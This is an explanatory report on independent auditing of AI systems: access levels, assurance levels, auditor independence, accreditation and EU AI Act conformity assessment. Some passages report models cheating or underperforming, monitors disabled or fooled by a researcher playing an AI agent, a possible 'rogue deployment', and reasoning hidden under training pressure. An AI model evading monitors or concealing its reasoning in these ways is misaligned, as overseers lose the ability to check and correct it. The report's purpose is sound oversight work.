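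Black-box access, which lets an auditor query a system but not look inside it, is enough to find failures that show up in ordinary outputs. An auditor with recorded calls could discover that the emergency-call software misranks callers with strong accents, a failure the company's documents won't mention if nobody there has noticed it. But, as with any test, a clean run of queries can't prove there are no failures. Querying also doesn't show how each part of a system works on its own. If a filter in front of the model blocks every dangerous request, the auditor learns nothing about what the model would do if the filter failed.

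Auditors can have different degrees of access to a model's internals. Grey-box access is partial and may include the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Reading this text can expose cheating that may not be apparent from a correct answer alone. *Progress Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, describes how an AI reviewer read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release and detected many cases of cheating. The reviewer's findings helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

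White-box access gives an auditor full access to a model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes as it handles an input), and lets the auditor train it further. Further training can bring out abilities that the developer suppressed in training. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor who can only query the model may see nothing but refusals, but retraining it can show what a thief could make a stolen copy do.

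Internals can also support a claim that something is absent. Suppose the emergency-call company says that its rankings ignore the caller's neighbourhood. An auditor who can only query the software has to try pairs of similar calls and look for differences in ranking. If the auditor also has the activations, they can train a simple classifier to guess the neighbourhood from them. If its guesses are no better than chance, the software probably has no such information to act on, although the classifier may be too weak to find it. Casper and colleagues make the same argument about a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views.

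Access to records of training and testing, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, can reveal faults in the evidence. The company's clean run on 3,000 calls is weak evidence if engineers used those recordings in development, and an auditor would have to check the development records to find out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a real case. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 model posed little risk of sabotage, partly because the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Penalising a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning, so METR asked how much pressure of this kind there had been. Anthropic first answered that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have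 been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Interviews can reveal what the records leave out. The records may show an engineer's signature on every release of the emergency-call software, but only the engineer can tell the auditor that the deadline left no time to listen to the calls before signing.

Finally, an auditor can inspect governance and security: who may approve a release, who can overrule them, and who can access the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public product well but its stored weights poorly. A thief could then run the model without the company's safeguards, and no test of the public product would reveal the danger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher worked at Anthropic, with access to internal systems, and played the part of an AI agent trying to evade the software that monitors such agents.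 The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore concluded that current models would find evasion very difficult, because they do their hard reasoning in writing.

Since 2024 the debate has shifted towards how much access each audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends querying as the minimum for any audit, because it produces evidence about the actual system, works whatever the system's design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, 2026) proposes three levels to define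 it, ranging from querying with minimal information to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information.

Practice has changed more slowly. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators could still only query models as of December 2025, and rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic documents about training.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors may reach the same favourable conclusion, one after three weeks of queries and the other after a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The level does not grade the company's safety, so an audit at a high level could establish very firmly that its safeguards are poor.

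| Level | Scope and duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months at least | A partial view of internals; samples of training and test logs; full safety cases; incident records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
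| AAL-3, high | The whole company, for several years | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

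The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the most important for companies now. An AAL-1 auditor of the emergency-call company would run some calls of its own, read the safety procedures and ask managers how they work. It could find a dangerous fault that shows up in ordinary tests, or an obvious gap in the documents. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests and compare the company's release records with its policy, so it could discover that the company had published only its best results. Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with the "reasonable assurance" that financial auditors give. They acknowledge that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

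They describe AAL-1 as "the peak of current practices in AI" and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They think the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

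The levels rank audits by how much access and effort they involve, not by how often they have been shown to catch faults. A weak team with months of full access could miss faults that a better team would find in a week of queries.

### Why deception is so hard to rule out

An auditor who checks a statement knows where to look. Suppose the emergency-call company made 50 releases last year and says that an engineer signed off every one. The auditor picks 20 at random and asks for the signatures. If the company had carelessly missed the sign-off on five releases, the sample would have about a 93 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But if the company had left those five off the list it gave the auditor, the chance would be zero, even if the auditor checked all 45 releases on the list.

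To rule out deception, an auditor must show that nothing important is missing, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Even a small omission can matter a great deal. For example, an employee can switch off a safety feature with a minor change to the software, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

The auditor therefore needs evidence that the company can't edit. For the emergency-call software, the dispatch service's log of installed versions might expose the missing releases. When a frontier developer uses a model only internally, no customer keeps such a log, so researchers have turned to computing hardware. Training a large model occupies many chips for a long time. In compute accounting, the auditor establishes how many chips a company has and checks the company's account of what each one did. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few to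 train a large model, the company cannot have secretly trained one on those chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest checking such accounts by re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They warn that the method could fail if a developer spread one training run over many small data centres, some of which the auditor might not be watching, or if better algorithms reduced the computing power that a dangerous model requires.

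At AAL-4 the auditor must also allow for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Proposed methods include unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and taking sample chips apart to look for hidden changes. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and think an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China might need it. Scher and Thiergart, also considering agreements between rival states, judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would take years of research. They were more hopeful about physical inspection, which can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

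Few buyers need this much certainty. The dispatch service mainly needs to know that the company hasn't made a serious mistake, and AAL-2 might be enough for that. But a government that suspects a rival of hiding a dangerous model would have little use for an audit that relies on the rival's honesty.

### Why audit the whole company

A finding can be true of the model an auditor examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A frontier developer runs many systems, including research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the best-known product may miss a more dangerous system.

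Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation may still help with it when other software breaks the task into innocent-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls around a worrying model may keep the risk low. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. Examining governance also helps an auditor decide how far to trust the company's documents, because it shows who wrote them and what incentives they had.

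Auditors need to examine systems that a company uses only internally because their risks begin before any release. In early 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR could not have reached these conclusions by testing public products, because the conclusions depended on how the companies used and monitored their agents.

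Even when a frontier developer has been thoroughly audited, its customers still have to test what they build on its models. If the emergency-call company built its software on an audited model, the audit wouldn't show how well the software ranks calls. Brundage and colleagues expect separate assessments of how companies use frontier models in high-risk settings.

### When a conclusion expires

An audit conclusion, like a safety case, can go out of date when the company releases a new model. It can also go out of date when the emergency-call model stays the same but an engineer changes the threshold for the top band, or a new transcription program starts giving the model different text. Even if none of the software changes, the dispatch service might begin using it to decide which callers should speak to a nurse instead of getting an ambulance.

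Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and automated tools would monitor settings and behaviour for changes. It is difficult to decide which changes should require a new audit. Developers update AI systems far more often than manufacturers change most regulated products, and the field has not agreed on how large a change must be.

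The auditor first has to establish that customers are getting the system it assessed. The model can change even during a test. Brundage and colleagues report that providers of frontier models have updated them during evaluations, and have substituted weaker ones at busy times without telling the evaluators.

If the dispatch service runs the software on its own machines, it can easily check that its copy matches the one the auditor assessed. The auditor computes a hash of the assessed program, a short string that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered the program, and the service compares it with the hash of its own copy. But most frontier models run on the developer's servers, where customers see only the outputs. An auditor can instead give the assessed model a fixed set of prompts, repeat them later, and test statistically whether the pattern of answers has changed. This "fingerprint"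 may detect altered weights, but researchers don't yet understand its limits well. They have done little work on whether it would detect changes to the model's standing instructions or filters. A dishonest company might also recognise the prompts and send them to the assessed model instead of the current one.

Scher and Thiergart described a stronger check that uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. It lets the auditor confirm, without seeing the weights or code, that they are the same in evaluation and deployment. But they doubted that existing chips could resist an attack by a well-resourced state.

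### Assessments in 2025 and 2026

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. The review ran from 20 August to late October 2025. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, sample data from its alignment tests, and answers to a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. To check for misrepresentation, the reviewers wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. They managed to interview only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. They could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power for the newer model.

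The review still changed the report. An earlier draft listed six significant and 17 minor issues. After both sides made revisions, the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that its alignment tests would have revealed a model that recognised them as tests. A single interview is also a weak check on a whole company's answers.

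A reviewer can accept a company's conclusion but find its evidence inadequate, so agreement alone doesn't show that the company made its case. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey that provided little information about the overall risk, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". The reviewers would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but they accepted it because of later evidence, including their own tests of the model.

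METR's study of four companies in early 2026 had a much wider scope than a typical AAL-1 audit because it covered several developers and their internal systems. METR still took some important facts on trust, such as the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing each model at release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October 2026 and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it free use of their models.

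Government bodies have also had more time and deeper access than most outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Testing by most other assessors rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often lasted only days, whereas aviation certification takes months. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release and no explicit third-party assessment of any frontier company's safety culture.

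### Confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access. A leak could give trade secrets to competitors, and a criminal with a copy of the weights could run the model without safeguards. Details of how a company blocks weapons research could help people get around the blocks. An auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Privacy law and export controls may also restrict who can see some of the material.

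Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal protections against leaks from audits. A company could let auditors analyse a model's internals remotely, through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. The interface would need careful design, because some seemingly harmless outputs would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them for the company to run on the real one. For unrestricted access, they could work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and penalties would deter leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak information, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

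Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues describe a pilot in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer. So far, the pilot has covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

The public can't sign a confidentiality agreement, so publication needs a different solution. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Everyone else would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The sabotage review worked in a similar way. METR read Anthropic's report with and without redactions, confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, and judged that the redactions reasonably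 balanced commercial secrecy and transparency. Anthropic had the right to check METR's review for confidential information before publication, but requested no changes.

Marked redactions at least show readers that something is missing. Anthropic's February 2026 report had no redactions for the reviewers to assess, but it relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that the company only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the reviewers did not consider whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate. The miscounted survey answer was in a summary, so an auditor who vouches for a public report would need to check the evidence behind the summaries as well as the redacted text.

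## Auditor independence and competence

An auditor with full access to a company can still write the report the company wants. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays its fee and decides whether to rehire it.

### How the conflict arises

Suppose the emergency-call company needs an audit before a dispatch service will sign a contract, and asks three firms for quotes. All three know that it wants a favourable report and may not rehire a firm that finds serious faults. This gives the company influence over the audit without bribing anyone. Other companies will notice which firms write favourable reports, so a reputation for leniency brings in new clients as well as keeping old ones. Competition on price adds to the problem, because the cheapest way to produce a report is to do very little testing.

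Credit ratings show a similar pattern. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

An auditor with no financial tie to the company can still depend on it for methods, data and tools. If the auditor adopts the company's definition of a critical call, it will miss any emergency that the definition leaves out. If it tests on the company's recordings, it may miss the patients who died before reaching a hospital. If it uses the company's scoring script, it inherits the script's bugs. Changing who pays the auditor would not fix these problems. Conversely, an auditor with its own recordings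 and scripts may find a serious fault and then play it down to keep the client.

### The Gujarat experiment

Good evidence on the financial conflict comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

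The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper sampling and analysis at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system, which ran for two years from 2009 and made four changes:

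1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

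The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors that this might happen. They could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

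The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. But auditors in the new system still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the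 limits, so those factories stood to lose the most from an honest report.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had their own effect. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a factory could secretly pay its auditor for a good report. If factories chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would still win business. If the fee were too low, even a randomly assigned auditor couldn't afford to do the work.

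### What counts as a correct reading of an AI system

AI auditors face the same incentives, but their work is harder to back-check than chimney emissions readings. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar results. If an auditor's readings are consistently lower than the back-checks, the regulator has good reason to suspect the auditor.

Some claims about AI allow a similar check. A second team could run the same release of the emergency-call software on new recordings from the same region and count the misranked calls. But comparisons are noisy when errors are rare. If the true error rate is one in a thousand, one honest team could find no mistakes in 3,000 calls and another could find six. A regulator would have to compare results over many audits before it could fairly reward or punish an audit team.

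There is no single correct answer to whether the company's procedures are adequate. Competent auditors can disagree, for example, about how many calls an engineer should review before a release. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second auditor, they would learn to predict the second auditor's opinion, including that auditor's mistakes. A reviewer can still check whether the auditor did the work it described and whether the evidence supports its conclusion.

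A regulator could also test auditors by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For the emergency-call software, the regulator might give the auditor a copy that ranks every call from one neighbourhood too low. The regulator would know what the auditor should find because it had created the fault. This would only test whether auditors can find the kinds of fault the regulator thought of, and the company would have to help prepare the copy.

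Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms for 473 factories. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and few auditors have the skills to assess them, so a random choice could easily pick an unsuitable one. The method would work better for ordinary products like the emergency-call software. Even then, accurate reports might change little without a regulator willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

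### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ban financial ties between auditors and their clients other than the audit fee. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit. A similar rule for AI could stop auditors from consulting for a developer they audit or owning its shares. But many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, so a strict ban would exclude some of the best auditors. Auditors would also still have a reason to please the client, because the client pays their fee.

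Another remedy is rotation, which forces a company to change auditors every few years. An auditor that is leaving anyway has less to lose from a critical report, and its successor may notice what it missed. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for mandatory rotation in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Each new auditor needs time to learn how the company works, which is a serious drawback at the higher AI Assurance Levels because they depend on years of continuous access. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, because the factories still chose the next auditor.

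Paying auditors from a central pool stops the client from controlling the fee, but it helps much less if the client still chooses the auditor. Central payment is also expensive. The Gujarat pool paid almost twice the usual price, and the back-checks cost extra. Audits of frontier developers cost far more, so a government would probably have to charge developers a levy to pay for them. A flat fee also rewards auditors for doing as little as possible, so someone has to check their work. A cheaper measure is to make clients pay before they know the result. New York's attorney general reached such an agreement with credit rating agencies in 2008. An auditor paid in advance can't lose that fee by writing an unfavorable report, but the client can still hire a different auditor the next year.

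Governments can also regulate auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. An auditor that could lose its right to practise has a strong reason to refuse a client's request for a lenient report. The US FRONTIER bill would similarly require licences for the private bodies that judge AI developers' risk controls.

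The power to punish auditors achieves little if nobody checks their work. Gujarat's regulator could already disqualify dishonest auditors, but it reviewed most reports only as a formality. An AI audit regulator would need staff who could repeat difficult tests, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. It would also need access to the same confidential material as the auditors.

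Public funding doesn't make an assessor fully independent. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't depend on developers for income, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. It relies on their goodwill, so a company that disliked a critical report could refuse access to its next model, much as a paying client could hire a different assessor.

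### Competence

Even an independent auditor may be bad at the job, and the buyer may not be able to tell. The dispatch service wants an audit because it can't judge the software on its own, so it will also struggle to judge the auditor's tests.

Accreditation is meant to solve this problem. Accreditation bodies can use the requirements in ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, to assess the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Agreements between accreditation bodies can extend some of the resulting trust to other countries. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that ISO/IEC 42006 covers impartiality but not whether auditors use the same AI models as the systems they audit, or whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

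The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of third-party assurance in its September 2025 roadmap:

| Route | What earns approval | Main benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering or certifying professionals | A person with the necessary skills | Buyers can see which firms employ qualified people | The field needs training courses and must agree on what the profession covers |
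| Certifying processes | A method, such as a bias audit | Services become more consistent and easier to sell abroad | Certification is slow and expensive, and makes methods harder to update |
| Accrediting firms | An organisation that does assurance work | Buyers know that the firm is competent and impartial | Firms offer such different services that general requirements are hard to write |

The government decided to start with the professionals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two routes. The roadmap warns that certifying a method now could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. It also cites cybersecurity, where certification under one international scheme took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. The government also thought it was too early for a regulated professional body, so it planned to begin with a voluntary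 code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need.

Registration does little about the conflict of interest. It applies to individual auditors, but their employer signs the contract and decides how long the audit will take. A qualified auditor with too little time may still miss a fault, or may find it and be pressured to soften the report. A code of ethics could give that auditor grounds to refuse, especially if breaking it meant removal from the register. A voluntary code is weaker, because someone who leaves the register can continue to work.

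In June 2026, the government launched a consortium to develop the profession. BCS, the British professional body for IT, leads it, and the other members include UKAS, the national standards body BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year, including the code of ethics, a skills framework and requirements for the information companies should give assessors. People will probably show that they follow the code through a professional register. techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, expects AI auditors to be the first to get a professional certificate (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026).

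In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the consortium's code, skills framework and information requirements as under way, and said that the sector still had no professional body to uphold standards. On 30 November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) said that the consortium was "driving work on the profession". Britain's National Physical Laboratory has also opened a Centre for AI Measurement. If it developed measures that different assessors could share, AI audits would be easier to back-check.

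### When the auditor is an AI

Auditors now use AI agents to do some of their testing, which creates another way to lose independence. If an auditor's agent is built on the same language model as the emergency-call software it tests, it may well misunderstand a caller who describes chest pain as "an elephant on my chest", just as the software does, and approve the software's ranking of the call.

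In September 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading audits of AI agents on three scales: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the system it audits, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, instructions, safeguards and tools | The agent's own account |
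| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some of the same tools or safeguards | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | A different model, vendor and set of tools | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights | No shared AI components, and an independent source of data | Records from protected hardware that proves which program made them |

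The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, so even an auditor appointed by a regulator scores 0 overall if it uses the same model as the system it checks. If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the audit can't score above 1 for shared technology. AI can gather evidence at any grade, but a named person must sign the conclusion.

A short calculation shows why a shared model matters so much. Suppose the system and the AI auditor each miss a certain kind of fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is

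*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If the system and the auditor each miss 10 per cent of faults (*p* = 0.1) and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 1 per cent of the time. If their misses are perfectly correlated, both miss it 10 per cent of the time, and the auditor adds nothing. The auditor catches a share (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ) of the faults that the system misses, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That share is 90 per cent when ρ is 0 and 45 per cent when ρ is 0.5.

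Using more AI auditors helps less than one might expect, because even models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. The top grade for shared technology therefore requires a varied group of models or checks that don't use AI, such as a simple program that compares the software's rankings with hospital records.

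Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how many faults different audits would catch in an agent that matches invoices to orders. They considered four categories of fault, including duplicate invoices and an operator rewriting the log. An internal team that used the same model family and ordinary logs would catch and report 5.9 per cent of the faults in two categories and none in the other two, because those would leave no trace in the logs. An outside firm with the same model family but better records would catch 8.9 per cent in its worst category. An internal team with different technology and the best records would catch 51.6 per cent in its worst category.

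These results suggest that changing the auditor's technology matters more than changing who employs the auditor, but they depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that 90 per cent of the faults a same-model auditor misses are missed for a reason it shares with the system. The second is that an outside firm reports 90 per cent of the faults it finds, even when the audited company pays it. The Gujarat auditors were also paid by the companies they audited, and they reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the particle limit when the true figure was about 59 per cent. Some of them may never have taken the readings, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the second assumption is optimistic.

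Taking the lowest grade also has drawbacks. The internal team with different technology gets an overall grade of 1, even though in the calculation it does better in its worst category than an audit with grade 2 on all three scales. A high evidence grade shows only that nobody altered the records. An auditor could learn nothing about the night shift from a perfectly secure log of daytime calls, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to state separately what their records cover.

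Nobody has yet tested whether audits with higher grades find more faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in AI agents and having other agents audit them, with some auditing agents built on the same model as the agents they audit and some on different ones. The only outside user of the grading scheme so far is a company that sells verification services. It gave its own records a 2 for both control of the auditor and evidence, although a self-assessment scores 0 for control under the scheme.

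## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The law where a company sells an AI product determines whether the product needs an independent assessor. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act lets most companies that make "high-risk" AI systems assess those systems themselves. It entered into force in August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

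Suppose the dispatch service is in an EU country and the emergency-call company is outside the EU. Under the Act, the company is the provider, which has most of the duties, and the dispatch service is the deployer. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the documents available for the authorities.

### From classification to monitoring

The company first has to work out whether its software is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device, or because of how it is used. The list of high-risk uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls" or set priorities for sending ambulances, so it covers the company's software.

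A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that cuts silences out of recordings might qualify, but one that helps decide who gets the next ambulance would not. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples.

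The remaining steps come from the Act's original text, which the Council of the EU (2024) published, and from the 2026 amendments.

| Step | Evidence | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Foreseeable harms, including harms from misuse, with the measures against them and the results of tests | Authorities on request, and any outside assessor |
| Technical documentation | The system's design, data, test reports and known limits | The same; the company keeps it for ten years |
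| Logging | Automatic records of what the system did | The company or the dispatch service, whichever controls the logs, for at least six months; authorities on request |
| Quality management | Written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents | Authorities on request, and any outside assessor |
| Conformity assessment | The company's own checks or an outside assessor's certificate | Authorities on request; the public database lists any certificate |
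| EU declaration of conformity | A signed statement that the system meets the Act's requirements | Authorities on request; the public database holds a copy |
| CE marking | The mark that products carry when their makers declare that they meet EU law | Anyone who uses the software |
| Registration | The system's purpose, basic logic and instructions for use | The public, through an EU database |
| Monitoring after sale | Data on performance in use, and reports of serious incidents | The company; incident reports go to the authorities |

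The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no maximum error rate. The company must choose its own measures and thresholds before it tests, so the limit of one misranked call in a thousand would be its own choice. It would record the error-free test on 3,000 calls in the technical documentation, in a dated report signed by the people responsible. The test data must also suit the place where customers will use the system, so recordings from the company's home country would probably not be enough.

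The company also has to decide what to log. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. For other systems, the logs must make it possible to trace risks and monitor operation. An investigator looking into a death would want to know which version of the system ranked the call, what rank it gave the call and whether a dispatcher overruled it, but a careless company might record only the first two.

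The dispatch service receives the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy, but the Act gives it no right to the full technical documentation. If the service wants the test reports, it should ask for them in the contract. As a public body, it must assess the effects on callers' fundamental rights before it uses the system, and send the results to the authorities. It must then register its use of the system.

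If a caller dies and the low ranking probably contributed, the company must notify the authorities within ten days of learning of the death. A substantial modification, such as a new purpose, requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

### When a company needs an outside assessor

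The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out two routes for assessing high-risk systems, one with an outside assessor and one without. Most uses on the Annex III list take the second.

Under the internal control route, according to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that the development process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. The provider does not have to show any of this to anyone outside the company before the product goes on sale.

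Under the other route, a notified body, which is an assessor designated by an EU country, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If it cannot verify conformity any other way, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. Most outside evaluators of frontier models have had much less access.

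| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including emergency calls), policing, migration, justice and elections | Internal control |
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition, where the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards | The provider chooses either route |
| The same biometric systems, where those standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | Notified body |
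| Regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in the product's own law, which may require a notified body |

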